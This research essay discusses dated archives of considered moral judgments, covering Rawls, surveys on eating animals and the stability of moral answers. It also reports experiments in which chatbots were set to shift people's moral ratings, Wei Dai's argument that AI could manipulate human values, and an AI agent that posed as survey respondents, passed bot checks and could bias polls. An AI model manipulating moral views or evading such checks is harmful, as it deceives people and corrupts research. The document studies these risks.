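# Building Dated Archives of Considered Moral Judgments

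## What a dated archive of moral judgments is and what it is for

A dated archive of moral judgments is a preserved collection of what people think is right and wrong, and why, with dates that later readers can check. The idea draws on moral philosophy, which has long worked with people's considered judgments, and on survey research and archiving, which have methods for collecting and preserving them. The main reason to build one now is that AI systems have begun to influence both people's moral views and the records of those views, so later researchers may want evidence from before that influence grew.

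Suppose a researcher in 2045 asks whether people in the United States in 2021 thought it wrong to eat animals, how sure they were, and on what grounds. *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey* (Ladak and Anthis, 2022) reports answers for October 2021 from a sample of 1,532 US adults, balanced against the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity and income. Among those who gave an opinion, 74.6% felt discomfort with the animal farming industry and 49.1% supported a ban on slaughterhouses. She can't answer her first question from either figure, because a person can be uneasy about the industry and still think that eating meat is fine if farmers treat the animals well, and people can favour or oppose a ban for many reasons besides whether the thing banned is wrong.

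The 49.1% is also less solid than it looks. In Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming*, a retest from the summer of 2022, 700 respondents read arguments for and against a slaughterhouse ban before answering. Support was 20.4% among those who only answered and 7.9% among those who also had to explain their answer. The two estimates have wide, overlapping margins (11.0% to 34.7% and 4.3% to 14.0%), so the effect of asking for reasons is uncertain. A second survey of 2,698 people, all of whom had to give reasons, found 15.7% support. The drop from the earlier surveys is clearer. Rethink Priorities puts support in those surveys at roughly 39% to 43% when people without an opinion are included in the total, about twice the highest figure in the retest. Some of the gap may come from a different pool of respondents or from the particular arguments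 they read. Even so, the researcher of 2045 could have the exact percentage and its date and still be wrong about what it meant.

She might look for a survey that asks about morality directly. The polling firm Gallup has asked Americans since 2001 whether various practices are morally acceptable or morally wrong. Its May 2021 list has 20 items, of which three concern animals (wearing fur, medical testing and cloning), but none concerns eating them. In April 2023, another pollster, YouGov, asked 1,000 US adult citizens which species it is morally acceptable for other people to eat, and 86% accepted chicken, 81% cow and 78% pig. She could apply that result to 2021 only by assuming that opinion had not changed in between. PhilPapers asked professional philosophers directly in 2020, and in its *Survey Results* 48% held that eating both animals and animal products is permissible in ordinary circumstances,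 while 26% held that eating the products is permissible but eating the animals is not.

A percentage for or against doesn't show how sure people were. PhilPapers' figures, for example, combine philosophers who accept a position with those who only lean towards it. Someone looking for people's reasons would find only fragments. For its December 2021 survey *Vegans and vegetarians*, YouGov asked 274 vegans and 732 vegetarians to tick their reasons for changing their diet, and 17% ticked personal health. That is a motive for a diet, not necessarily a ground for a moral judgment. The survey also leaves out everyone who went on eating meat and thought it permissible, and their grounds are at least as much a part of the moral opinion of 2021.

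### Considered judgments

The researcher wants something close to what the American philosopher John Rawls meant by a considered judgment, which is a moral judgment made under conditions that favour good judgment, when the person is informed, calm, confident and stable in the view. Rawls gave his first account in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), where he asked whether there is a reasonable procedure for deciding between competing interests. He started by defining a competent judge as someone who has normal intelligence, knows the ordinary facts of the world and the special facts of the case, looks for reasons on both sides, allows for his own biases, and can imagine other people's interests as if they were his own. Rawls left the judge's moral opinions out of the definition because he wanted to test principles against what such people decide, and the test would be circular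 if he had picked the judges for holding the right principles.

A competent judge's verdict is then a considered one if it meets seven conditions:

1. The judge is safe from the foreseeable consequences of the verdict, such as punishment.
2. The judge does not stand to gain from it in any immediate and personal way.
3. The case involves an actual conflict of interests, preferably one that is likely in ordinary life and not especially difficult. Hypothetical cases do not count.
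4. A careful inquiry into the facts has come first, and everyone concerned has had a fair opportunity to state their side.
5. The judge feels certain of the verdict.
6. The verdict is stable, meaning that competent judges at other times and places have decided similar cases the same way.
7. The verdict is intuitive with respect to ethical principles: the judge did not reach it by consciously and systematically applying one. It may still follow long reflection.

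An archive limited to judgments that meet every condition on this list would be nearly empty. The third condition rules out the imagined cases on which much moral survey work depends. The fourth is hard to apply to eating animals, because the animals cannot state their side. The sixth rules out contested questions. In Rawls's own example, a third of the judges decide a case one way, a third decide it the other way, and the rest do not know, so none of the verdicts is a considered judgment. Yet disagreement of that kind is part of what someone in 2045 would want to find out. A considered judgment in the 1951 sense also contains no reasons, only a verdict on which interest should prevail given the facts.

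Twenty years later, Rawls relaxed the account in *A Theory of Justice* (1971; revised edition, 1999). There he sets aside judgments that people make with hesitation, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain, which leaves the judgments of someone with the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide correctly. He does not exclude hypothetical cases there or require other judges to agree, and he treats the capacity to support a judgment with reasons as part of the sense of justice. This version suits an archive much better. The only condition worth keeping from the 1951 list is stability, in the weaker sense that the same person would give the same answer if asked again.

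A considered judgment can still be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* entry notes that a person can have the ability, opportunity and desire to decide well and still be grossly and confidently mistaken. Critics have also objected to excluding judgments that people aren't confident in. The entry gives the example of someone on the far right who feels some pull towards equality and liberty but has little confidence in it. Discarding this person's hesitant judgments would remove the best part of their outlook. It seems simple for an archive's collectors to avoid this problem by recording how confident each person was and letting later users decide which judgments to discard.

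### Reflective equilibrium

Rawls wanted considered judgments as material for a method that aims at reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by adjusting judgments and principles to each other until they cohere. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 78% of respondents accepted eating pigs and 18% accepted eating dogs, so at least 60% accepted eating pigs but not dogs. One of them might also believe that an animal's capacity for pain settles whether people may eat it. If pigs and dogs feel pain alike, her judgments conflict with that principle. She can change her mind about pigs or about dogs, or she can amend the principle, for instance by adding that a species' place as a household companion also matters (48% of respondents called that very important). Then she tries the amended principle on further cases.

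If she considers only principles that roughly fit what she already thinks, she reaches a narrow equilibrium, a tidier version of those views. To reach a wide one, she must weigh every plausible rival principle and the arguments for each, which may change her outlook radically. Rawls thought the wide kind was the one that matters in moral philosophy and doubted that anyone could fully reach it. He also described considered judgments in reflective equilibrium as "a definite if limited class of facts" against which to check a theory. But his method does not by itself require a public record of them. He wrote that, for the purposes of his book, only the views of the reader and the author count.

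### Judgment, preference, value and behaviour

Behaviour, preferences and values are easy to mistake for moral judgments. For example, a man in 2021 might buy chicken every week. His purchases are behaviour. Wanting chicken more than lentils is a preference. Caring that animals do not suffer is a value, a general concern that bears on many choices. He makes a moral judgment when he concludes that it is wrong to eat birds from crowded sheds, even if he goes on buying them.

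None of the four can substitute for the others. YouGov's figures on behaviour show that only 3% of US adults were vegetarians, while about three quarters of the people Ladak and Anthis surveyed were uneasy about the industry. Rethink Priorities cites research on a "vote-buy gap" over cage-free eggs, in which many people vote to ban a product they buy. Views about what the law or other people may demand also differ. In the 2017 wave of the *Animals, Food, and Technology* survey, 97% agreed that whether to eat animals is a personal choice and that nobody has the right to tell them what to do about it, yet nearly half of those with an opinion supported a ban on slaughterhouses. An archive that stored only one of these answers would give a one-sided picture of the people who gave both.

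### What the archive is for

In 2001, Gallup found that almost two thirds of Americans considered medical testing on animals morally acceptable. A later Gallup review of its trends put the share at a little under half, after a steady decline. We can see that decline only because Gallup asked the question in 2001. An earlier measurement that later ones can be compared against is called a baseline. Baselines can reveal value drift, which is change in what people value, whether or not they would endorse the change. A society's values drift if it reasons its way to a better view of animals or if it becomes indifferent to them without noticing, and a baseline alone doesn't show which has happened.

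An archive has four main uses. It can serve as a baseline for detecting value drift. It can supply evidence for later moral inquiry. *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?* defends public opinion as a source of considered judgments about cases, arguing that philosophers' own verdicts are biased by their principles. An archive can also act as a check on moral conclusions that people reach with the help of AI, by showing where those conclusions differ from what people thought before and which earlier reasons a defense of them would have to address. Finally, it can provide data for training or testing AI systems, for example to test whether a model accurately describes the moral views of a given year.

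### Why collection cannot wait

Moral judgments have to be collected while people hold them, though most of the other work on an archive can wait. In 2045 a researcher can rerun the statistics on an old survey, retranslate its free-text answers, or sort the reasons with tools that do not yet exist. But she cannot go back to 2021 and ask a respondent a new question. Someone who was alive then can tell her what he remembers thinking, but his report will be a judgment made in 2045 about 2021, after he has lived through whatever changed his mind. Sales and slaughter figures record behaviour even when nobody intends to keep a moral record, whereas a judgment that nobody voiced or wrote down leaves no comparable evidence.

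Gaps of this kind already exist. Gallup first asked about the morality of changing one's gender in May 2021, when 51% called it morally wrong and 46% morally acceptable. Its series on moral issues was then twenty years old, and earlier answers to that question can no longer be collected. YouGov asked its direct question about eating animals a little over four months after the public release of ChatGPT. Nothing suggests that the chatbot influenced those thousand respondents, though readers of later polls will have more reason to wonder about such influence. Only judgments from 2026 onward can still be collected.

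The argument establishes that an omission is permanent, but it does not determine which questions to ask, and the people who choose them do not know what people will care about in 2045. Gallup's editors left the topic out in 2001 because it had not yet become prominent, not because they were careless. Letting respondents answer in their own words helps a little, because they bring up matters that the questionnaire left out.

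### Whether anyone already does this

No established institution appears to have a stated mission of preserving dated, considered moral judgments, although a web search could easily miss a small project or one that publishes in a language other than English. The nearest stated aim belongs to The Human Record, a website started by one person, which describes itself as a time capsule "not of our technology or our wars, but of our values". It holds 50 entries on values such as compassion and honesty, a handful of parables, proverbs and moral tensions, and a growing set of testimonies, one per person, on what matters most. Its founder sends copies to the Internet Archive, which dates them, and invites the crawlers that gather text for training AI. But the founder selects some of the material and volunteers send in the rest. The collection has no sample of any population and no common set of questions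 on particular cases, so a researcher could not use it to estimate how many people in a given year thought something was wrong.

*Eon Ark* (Sounds Fun and Webb, 2024) is an art project about personhood hosted by the Berggruen Institute. Visitors answer a personality questionnaire about their fears and desires, and a language model uses their answers to build a replica of each person, intended to be stored in glass for a billion years. Any moral judgments the project records are incidental.

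Of the established surveys, the PhilPapers survey comes closest to having an archival purpose. Daily Nous' *What Philosophers Believe* reproduces a commentary in which David Bourget and David Chalmers list future historians of philosophy among the possible users of its results, remarking that "today's sociology is tomorrow's history". Nearly 1,800 philosophers responded, mainly from North America, Europe and Australasia.

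Researchers gathered most of the remaining material for other purposes, which shaped the questions they asked. Animal advocates, for example, have read the slaughterhouse figures as guidance on how bold their demands can be, and a question about bans is more useful for that than a question about right and wrong.

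## How AI changes moral views and the records of them

The evidence that AI influences moral views comes mostly from small experiments. The evidence that AI influences records of those views comes from attempts to detect AI-written text, and this evidence is better for web pages than for surveys.

### Wei Dai's argument

In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argued that AI could corrupt human values even if it were "aligned", meaning roughly that it tried to do what its users wanted. Machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they were trained on, and people can search for inputs that fool them, which researchers call adversarial examples. For instance, altering a few pixels in a photograph may cause an image classifier to mislabel it. Dai saw no reason to think that human values are free of the same weakness. He thought they probably make sense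 only in a fairly small range of situations, and that outside it people's reactions may be close to random.

A well-meaning AI could take people outside that range by accident. It might give them so much power, or such unfamiliar choices, that their moral thinking couldn't keep up. It might offer them pleasures they can't resist, like stronger versions of video games and social media. An AI trying to work out what somebody most wants could in effect be searching for whatever sets off the strongest reaction, much like a search for an adversarial example. A user who asks for a moral argument could receive one that is wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai granted that new technology would cause some of these problems without AI, but he expected AI to make them worse by speeding up invention more than it speeds up our understanding of how to handle inventions.

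Dai treated deliberate manipulation as a separate problem. If there are many AI systems with many owners, each owner has a reason to use AI to push other people's values in a direction that benefits the owner. He thought attackers would have the advantage. An attacker can easily check whether the target has accepted the new value, so an AI can learn from its successes. A defender has to tell manipulation from useful discussion, and it is unclear how anyone would teach a machine to do that. Cutting off all outside contact would keep manipulators out but would also stop a person's moral development. This puts people who are unsure of their values at a particular disadvantage, because they still hope to learn and so can't tell their AI to block every message that might change their minds.

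Several people who replied to Dai accepted that humans judge badly in some situations, but they disagreed about how far the comparison with machines goes. An AI safety researcher objected that people can reason explicitly and notice when something is wrong, and that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments far from the one where it evolved. Dai answered that explicit reasoning can also go wrong, sometimes for a long time, and suggested Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as cases where some humans had exploited this in others. Those are fair examples, though they also show how much damage persuaders can do without AI.

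In another reply, a commenter asked what it could mean for someone's values to be wrong, since values are the standard by which we judge everything else. Dai had no formal answer, but he pointed out that we already treat some values as more arbitrary than others. He said that a value caused by a cosmic ray hitting the brain seems to have less authority than one with a deep justification. An archive needs only a more modest standard, reflective endorsement, which means that people still approve of their own judgment after examining its reasons, its implications and the objections to it.

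People sometimes recognise a moral mistake only years afterwards, or only when they see what somebody thought before the mistake took hold. A dated archive would be most useful in those cases. A later commenter's dilemma overlooks them by assuming that people either can never recognise the situations in which their values misfire, so the problem has no solution, or can recognise them, so they are already safe.

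### Experiments on moral persuasion

Dai offered an analogy but no data. Psychologists have since tested whether talking to a chatbot changes people's moral judgments, which is a small part of the analogy.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Each participant then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral, non-moral conversation. The persuading chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above the midpoint of five, and for strictness if it was below. Participants rated the scenarios again straight afterwards, and 47 of them did so once more about two weeks later.

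Among those 47, the average rating where the chatbot argued for leniency fell from 7.48 to 6.98 straight afterwards and 6.81 two weeks later. Ratings in the control scenarios did not change significantly, going from 5.58 to 5.55 and then 5.38. The push towards strictness, which applied to only 26 people, raised the average from 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67. The abstract gives effect sizes as high as 2.07 (2.27 in the results) in Cohen's d, a difference measured in standard deviations, but these large values come from comparing people with their own earlier ratings. Comparison with the control chatbot gave a d of 0.18 straight afterwards and 0.41 two weeks later. These figures also need some caution, because the test statistic printed beside the 0.18 implies something closer to 0.5. According to the abstract, the effect grew over the two weeks, but the ratings at the two later points did not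 differ significantly.

Another weakness of the design is that the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the other side of the midpoint, and ordinary fluctuation would tend to move them the same way. Someone who gives an unusually high rating one day will usually give a lower one the next time. The control average could hide this because it mixes high and low ratings. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out fluctuation as the explanation, but choosing the direction at random would have been more convincing.

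*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments with chatbots built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers programmed one chatbot with deontological principles, which treat morality as a set of rules such as not harming people, and the other with utilitarian principles, which hold that the best act is the one that does the most good overall. Participants worked through 20 dilemmas about harmful acts. In ten, the harm leads to a better overall outcome, so the two theories conflict. In the other ten it doesn't, so both theories reject the act.

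This lets researchers score the two inclinations separately, using a method called process dissociation. Let *A* be the share of acts that a person rejects when the harm brings no overall benefit, and *B* the share rejected when it does. In the standard formulas, the utilitarian score is *U* = *A* − *B* and the deontological score is *D* = *B* / (1 − *U*). Someone who rejects nine of ten acts without an overall benefit and five of ten with one has a *U* of 0.4 and a *D* of about 0.83. A person can rise on one score without falling on the other.

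In the first experiment, 124 people answered the dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the two chatbots a week later, and answered them alone again two weeks after that. Right after the discussion, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological score and 0.98 in utilitarian score, with each group leaning toward its own chatbot's view. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. This experiment had no control group without a chatbot. The second experiment, which had 274 US participants in total, included such a group and found shifts of 0.77 and 0.67 relative to it, but had no follow-up.

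Participants in the second experiment also gave their views on 11 proposed policies, including legal euthanasia and restrictions on firearms, which the chatbots had not discussed. Lyu and colleagues found that the deontological chatbot raised people's deontological scores and that people with higher scores were less willing to vote for each of the 11. The utilitarian chatbot had no such indirect effect on any policy. The finding that the chatbot raised scores rests on random assignment, but the link between scores and voting is a correlation, so it is weaker evidence that the conversations changed anyone's politics.

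Neither experiment shows why people changed their views. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, looked into this with everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the promised $200 after finding a buyer who will pay $300. In their first study, 189 people in the UK read advice to act either selfishly or generously and then marked their view on a 100-point scale. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish. Whether the advice was attributed to ChatGPT or to a philosopher with a PhD made no significant difference, although people rated the philosopher as more reliable. GPT-4o wrote all of the advice, so the study doesn't show whether a real philosopher would have argued better or worse.

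In the second study, 490 people first tried either a sensible or an absurd AI adviser. The absurd one told someone with lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions. When both advisers then gave the same advice about a moral dilemma, they were about equally persuasive. The third study, with 663 people, varied the reasons given for the advice. A recommendation without reasons, lengthened by restating the dilemma, made answers about 7 points more selfish, and adding good reasons did not make it more persuasive. Ridiculous reasons, such as laptops becoming sentient, made answers about 7 points less selfish. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to AI advice as long as it seems good enough.

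A contributor to an archive who has deferred in this way can report a verdict without having their own grounds for it. Asking contributors whether AI influenced them won't reliably identify such cases. Participants in the third study mostly said that the AI had not affected their answers, even in the groups whose answers it had changed.

The three papers are good evidence that a chatbot can change moral judgments, and two of them found changes that lasted two weeks. They are much weaker evidence of how AI is changing moral opinion in general. The researchers decided what their chatbots would argue for, and none of them followed people using an ordinary assistant over months. Participants in both follow-ups judged the same cases they had discussed, so some may simply have remembered their earlier answers. None of the experiments compared a chatbot with a human who argued the case in their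 own words, and friends, teachers and preachers change people's moral views too. Teng and colleagues cite earlier work in which conformity to other people faded within about three days, but that comparison is across different experiments. Newer models have overtaken GPT-4o, so the effect sizes may not hold for the chatbots people use now.

Dai's accidental case remains almost untested. The study by Lyu and colleagues comes closest to testing it, because its chatbots had principles to reason from and no target rating to reach. However, most people's everyday assistants stick less closely to a given set of principles than those chatbots did.

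### AI-written text on the web

The change in written records is easier to measure. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled English-language pages that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025, and ran the longest paragraph from each page through Pangram's commercial AI-text detector. By mid-2025, the detector classified roughly 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from about zero before ChatGPT.

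In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of 10,000 English pages collected in July 2026. That sample includes pages written before ChatGPT's release. Among pages dated after the release, the share was over a third. Someone looking up moral opinions across the whole web will therefore find much less AI text than someone looking only at recent pages. The share also varied by domain. In the first half of 2026, it was about 9% on .com addresses, 5% on .org, and 1% on .edu and .gov.

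The close match between the two estimates for new pages is only limited evidence that they are accurate. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and these are not a random subset of the web, according to the methodology for Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* Both teams also used detectors from Pangram, which could make the same errors. Dolezal and colleagues tested four detectors before choosing Pangram's, which made no errors on their test passages of more than 50 words. They then applied for and received a research grant from the company to use it.

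Detectors are better at estimating the share of pages written by AI than at judging single pages. The open Pangram model that Pew Research Center used flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, most of them probably by mistake. It agreed with the company's commercial model on 96% of pages, but most pages are human-written, so two detectors would agree on most of them by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61. That is good enough to follow a trend, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether a particular essay on euthanasia belongs in an archive.

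Neither team looked at moral writing specifically, and a page counts as AI-assisted even if a person wrote it and used AI only to revise it, so the moral view on it may be entirely the writer's own. Dolezal and colleagues found that pages the detector classified as AI-generated or AI-assisted were 33% more similar to each other in meaning than the remaining pages, and that their average score for positive sentiment was about twice as high. A historian of opinion who took them all as human testimony could think that people had become more cheerful and more alike in their views. But the team found no significant evidence that factual errors had increased or that writing styles were converging as AI text spread.

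### AI answers in surveys

Answers to online surveys, like text on the web, may come from AI, even though the questions were meant for people. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that takes on the identity of an invented respondent, remembers its earlier answers and completes whole online questionnaires. The agent passed nearly all of the standard checks for bots and inattentive people, and it could bias poll results when instructed to. Westwood concludes that a coherent answer no longer shows that a human gave it, but he concedes that "we lack a precise metric of the scope of the problem".

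Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that he fails to distinguish three cases: a person using AI to help answer a survey, an AI agent completing a survey after a human gives it the link, and AI agents keeping up believable accounts in a survey company's panel over many surveys, by themselves and undetected. They say Westwood demonstrated the second but drew conclusions about the third, which is much harder because panel companies also check identities, devices and past behaviour. They also question a later paper in which Westwood and Samuel Frederick claimed to have measured real contamination, because it came without the questionnaire, the sampling method or the analysis. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published both of Westwood's papers, rejected the reply. The reply's co-authors include an employee of the survey company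 Prolific and a former adviser to it.

The most direct measurement also comes from Prolific. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Andrew Gordon and colleagues analysed about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and found that fewer than 1% contained text that a human probably had not written. For a thirteenth source, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the figure was around 16% of 400 responses. Gordon thinks most of those came from old-fashioned scripted bots, because the answers were poor, whereas the chatbots his team tested did better than humans on nearly all measures.

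Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detection tool, and Westwood told Retraction Watch that nobody outside the company can verify the results without access to the tool. In a trial, the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. A tool with a 2% false-alarm rate could produce that result by luck, so a measured rate of AI use below 1% can't be distinguished from zero. The trial also didn't include Westwood's own agent, which he had designed to escape detection.

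At present the evidence supports Rothschild and colleagues on how common autonomous agents are, and Westwood on what such agents can do. Gordon himself said he would not feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead. For an archive, though, the more pressing problem is probably people who paste in an AI's answer. Westwood cites a 2024 Prolific sample in which 34.3% of respondents reported using AI for open-ended questions. Tick-box answers are harder to embellish, but people give their reasons in open-ended ones, so an archive of considered judgments needs those most.

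### 2022 as a dividing line

People who want a cut-off for human records usually choose the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The web figures give this choice some support. The share of .com pages flagged by Pew's detector stayed at about 1.1% in every half-year of 2021 and 2022, then rose to 1.6% in the first half of 2023, 3.8% a year later and 9.4% in the first half of 2026. If the pages flagged before the release are mostly errors, public English-language text from that period contains very little AI writing that these detectors can find.

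Even for text, the change was gradual. OpenAI had offered GPT-3, an earlier text generator, to developers since 2020, and simpler programs had filled web pages with machine-made text before that. In early 2023 the flagged share was still barely above the error rate, so a page from that spring is much closer to one from 2021 than to one from 2026. Surveys have a different history. Scripted bots have troubled online surveys for decades, and a questionnaire from 2019 may contain more fake answers than a careful one from 2024. An interviewer who met people face to face in 2025 had little reason to worry about bots.

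The date is a much weaker boundary for moral views. Very few people had spoken to a capable chatbot by the end of 2022, while about half of US adults now use one and 24% do so daily, according to a survey that Bestvater and colleagues cite. Any influence chatbots have on moral opinion must therefore have built up over several years, at different speeds in different groups. AI was also already shaping opinion through social media, where companies had long used machine learning to choose which posts people saw. Dai was worrying about the addictive side of this four years before ChatGPT.

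Moral views also changed a great deal without AI. Compulsory schooling, newspapers, television and the decline of religious practice altered what people thought about sex, punishment, authority and the treatment of animals. Many people grew up with different assumptions from their grandparents, so much of this change happened without people thinking it over and endorsing it. Americans' acceptance of medical testing on animals, which Gallup has tracked since 2001, was falling long before AI chatbots were available to the public.

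It would be a mistake to treat judgments from 2021 as pure or as a standard to which later people ought to return. A researcher also cannot compare judgments from 2021 and 2031 and attribute the difference to AI, because opinion was already changing. She would need several earlier measurements to estimate where it was heading.

AI arguably differs from schools and television because hundreds of millions of people now have individual conversations with a few companies' models, and a company can change its model's answers for all of its users at once. That is a good reason to watch AI's influence closely and to want records from before it became widespread. But this difference depends on how many people use the models and what answers they get, and neither changed overnight in November 2022.

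The date is most useful for deciding how much evidence of human authorship an essay needs. If an English essay on the web was verifiably public before December 2022, a reader can presume that a person wrote it unless something suggests otherwise. For a later essay, the reader needs to know more about where it came from. Later material still has value, since even in mid-2026 the detector found no significant signs of AI in about two thirds of the newer dated pages. The rule works only if the date is genuine, because anyone can now generate an essay and label it 2019.

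## Telling considered judgments from passing responses

A person can give an honest, correctly dated answer that they would not have given the next day. Rawls's conditions for a considered judgment mostly concern a state of mind, which nobody can observe directly, but a collector can record five signs of it: what the person knew, how confident they were, how long they took, whether they had a personal stake, and whether they give the same answer on another day.

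Four of these are easy to record. A short factual quiz shows what someone knew, provided the archive also keeps a copy of everything they read. A rating scale beside each answer records confidence, software records how long the answer took, and a direct question (such as whether the person or a close relative has kidney disease) identifies the most obvious personal stakes. Repeating the question is harder because people have to come back. The research on repeated moral questions is mostly about who should get a scarce kidney and whether to sacrifice one life to save five.

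### Repeating the question

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked members of the public to choose which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient: child dependants, years of life the transplant would add, years on the waiting list, hours of work per week after the transplant, past violent crimes, daily alcoholic drinks before the diagnosis, obesity, and the chance that the body would reject the kidney. The study had five sessions, about two days apart on average, with 60 comparisons in each. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the facts and swapped the patients' positions so that people would not recognise the repeats.

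The repeated cases differed in difficulty. In two, seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In another two, each patient had two facts in their favour and the rest were equal. In the last two, four facts favoured each patient. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. On average, they changed their answer about 6% to 20% of the time, more often in the harder cases.

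The measure behind these figures is response stability, the share of a person's answers to one repeated question that match their most frequent answer:

response stability = (times the person gave their most frequent answer) / (times they answered the question)

Someone who sees a comparison ten times and picks the same patient eight times has a response stability of 0.8. The score cannot fall below 0.5, because one of the two patients always gets at least half the answers.

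Someone with a high score can still contradict themselves fairly often. Suppose a woman gives her usual answer 90% of the time, independently on each occasion, and a collector asks her twice. The chance that she gives her usual answer first and the other one second is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the reverse order has the same chance, so she contradicts herself in 18% of pairs. In general, someone who gives their usual answer with probability *p* contradicts themselves in a fraction 2*p*(1 − *p*) of pairs, which is 32% when *p* is 0.8.

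The score also makes people with no view look more stable than they are, because it counts whichever answer they gave most often. Somebody who flipped a coin every time would score about 0.62 on average over ten presentations, 0.66 over six and 0.75 over two. An archive should therefore store the number of presentations alongside any stability score.

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), a smaller study from the same research group, gives a better idea of what unstable answers look like. It ran up to ten sessions over two weeks and analysed 19 people in one experiment and 52 in another. In the larger experiment, response stability averaged above 99% for comparisons where nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% for controversial ones. Only five of the 52 people answered all six repeated cases the same way every time. Accidental selections probably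 explain little of this, because a window asked people to confirm each choice and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials.

People's choices were least stable when the two patients seemed about equally deserving by their own standards, which Boerstler and colleagues estimated from all the choices each person made. Some people may have been indifferent. A person who thinks two patients have equal claims can pick one patient one day and the other the next without changing her view, but a forced-choice questionnaire will record her as inconsistent. This is a good reason for an archive to let people answer that neither option is better, and to keep that answer separate from "I don't know".

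### Noise and real revision

Stable answers to six cases don't guarantee a stable outlook. A man might start out caring mainly about dependants and end up caring mainly about years of life gained, yet pick the same patients in the repeated cases because both considerations favour them. Keswani and colleagues therefore also measured change in the way each person seemed to decide. For every session they fitted a statistical model to the person's 60 choices, giving each fact about the patients a weight. They then had the models from two sessions predict the same 10,000 random comparisons and calculated

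model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two models agree on 85% of comparisons and chance alone would produce 50%, model stability is 0.35/0.50 = 0.7. Agreement fell as the gap between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

Part of this instability comes from the method. Sixty choices are not many for estimating how someone weighs several facts, so even a perfectly consistent person would get slightly different models from session to session. Boerstler and colleagues checked this in their own data by simulating a decision-maker who always applied the same rule. Models fitted to the simulated sessions agreed on 88.6% of comparisons, compared with 79.6% for real people, so more than half of the disagreement between a real person's models could be fitting error. The later study's correction for chance does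 not remove that error.

Keswani and colleagues split their participants at the median on both measures. 147 people were relatively stable on both, and 153 were relatively unstable on both. Another 49 had stable answers but shifting models, and 55 had the opposite pattern. People with stable answers increasingly relied on whichever fact mattered most to them. Those who were unstable on both measures used the most facts and kept changing how much weight they gave each one. Neural networks trained on each person's own answers had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher when predicting this group's later choices than when predicting those of people who were stable on both.

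The researchers distinguish legitimate changes in judgment, such as those that develop with exposure and reflection, from arbitrary ones caused by tiredness or wandering attention. They could not tell which they had observed. Someone who stops looking at seven of the eight facts may have worked out what she thinks matters, or may be bored after 200 comparisons. They conclude that choices alone can't show which kind of change occurred and that future studies need to collect people's reasons, which the next section discusses.

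The design does allow one partial check. Each case appeared twice within a session of about 22 minutes, and a person who answers the same case differently in that time has probably not changed her moral views. Contradictions within a session therefore give a rough estimate of noise. If contradictions are more common between sessions, the excess may reflect real change. Keswani and colleagues have released their data, so others could make this comparison.

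### Evidence from other moral questions

People also change their answers to moral questions that involve fewer numbers than choosing between kidney patients. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) tested six sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save five people by causing the death of one. They asked 288 people, nearly all from the UK, to rate on a seven-point scale whether the person should do it, and asked again six to eight days later with the characters' names changed. On average, 49% of ratings changed and 14% crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. The share that crossed ranged from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma.

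The 14% counts contradictions between two answers, while the kidney figures count departures from a usual answer, so they aren't directly comparable. By the formula above, a person who gives their usual answer about 92% of the time would contradict themselves in roughly 14% of pairs. Answers to the dilemmas were therefore probably near the steadier end of the kidney results, although the midpoint option complicates the comparison.

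The correlation between the two rounds was 0.66. Helzer and colleagues had earlier found the same correlation for people's average answers across five dilemmas, and concluded that the judgments were highly consistent. Both descriptions are fair, because a person's general inclination can persist while their verdicts on single cases change. An archive meant to record someone's view on, say, killing animals for food should therefore cover several cases. The problem also extends beyond dilemmas, since *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) found similar stability for items from two general moral questionnaires as for dilemmas.

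Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also tested whether people had changed their answers for a reason. They expected reasoned changes to last, so they invited everyone back for a third round and analysed the 241 people who finished it on time and passed an attention check. People who had crossed the midpoint between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of crossing it again. Scores for open-minded thinking did not predict who changed. Around 16% said they had changed their mind about at least one dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it with others, and these people accounted for about a fifth of the crossings.

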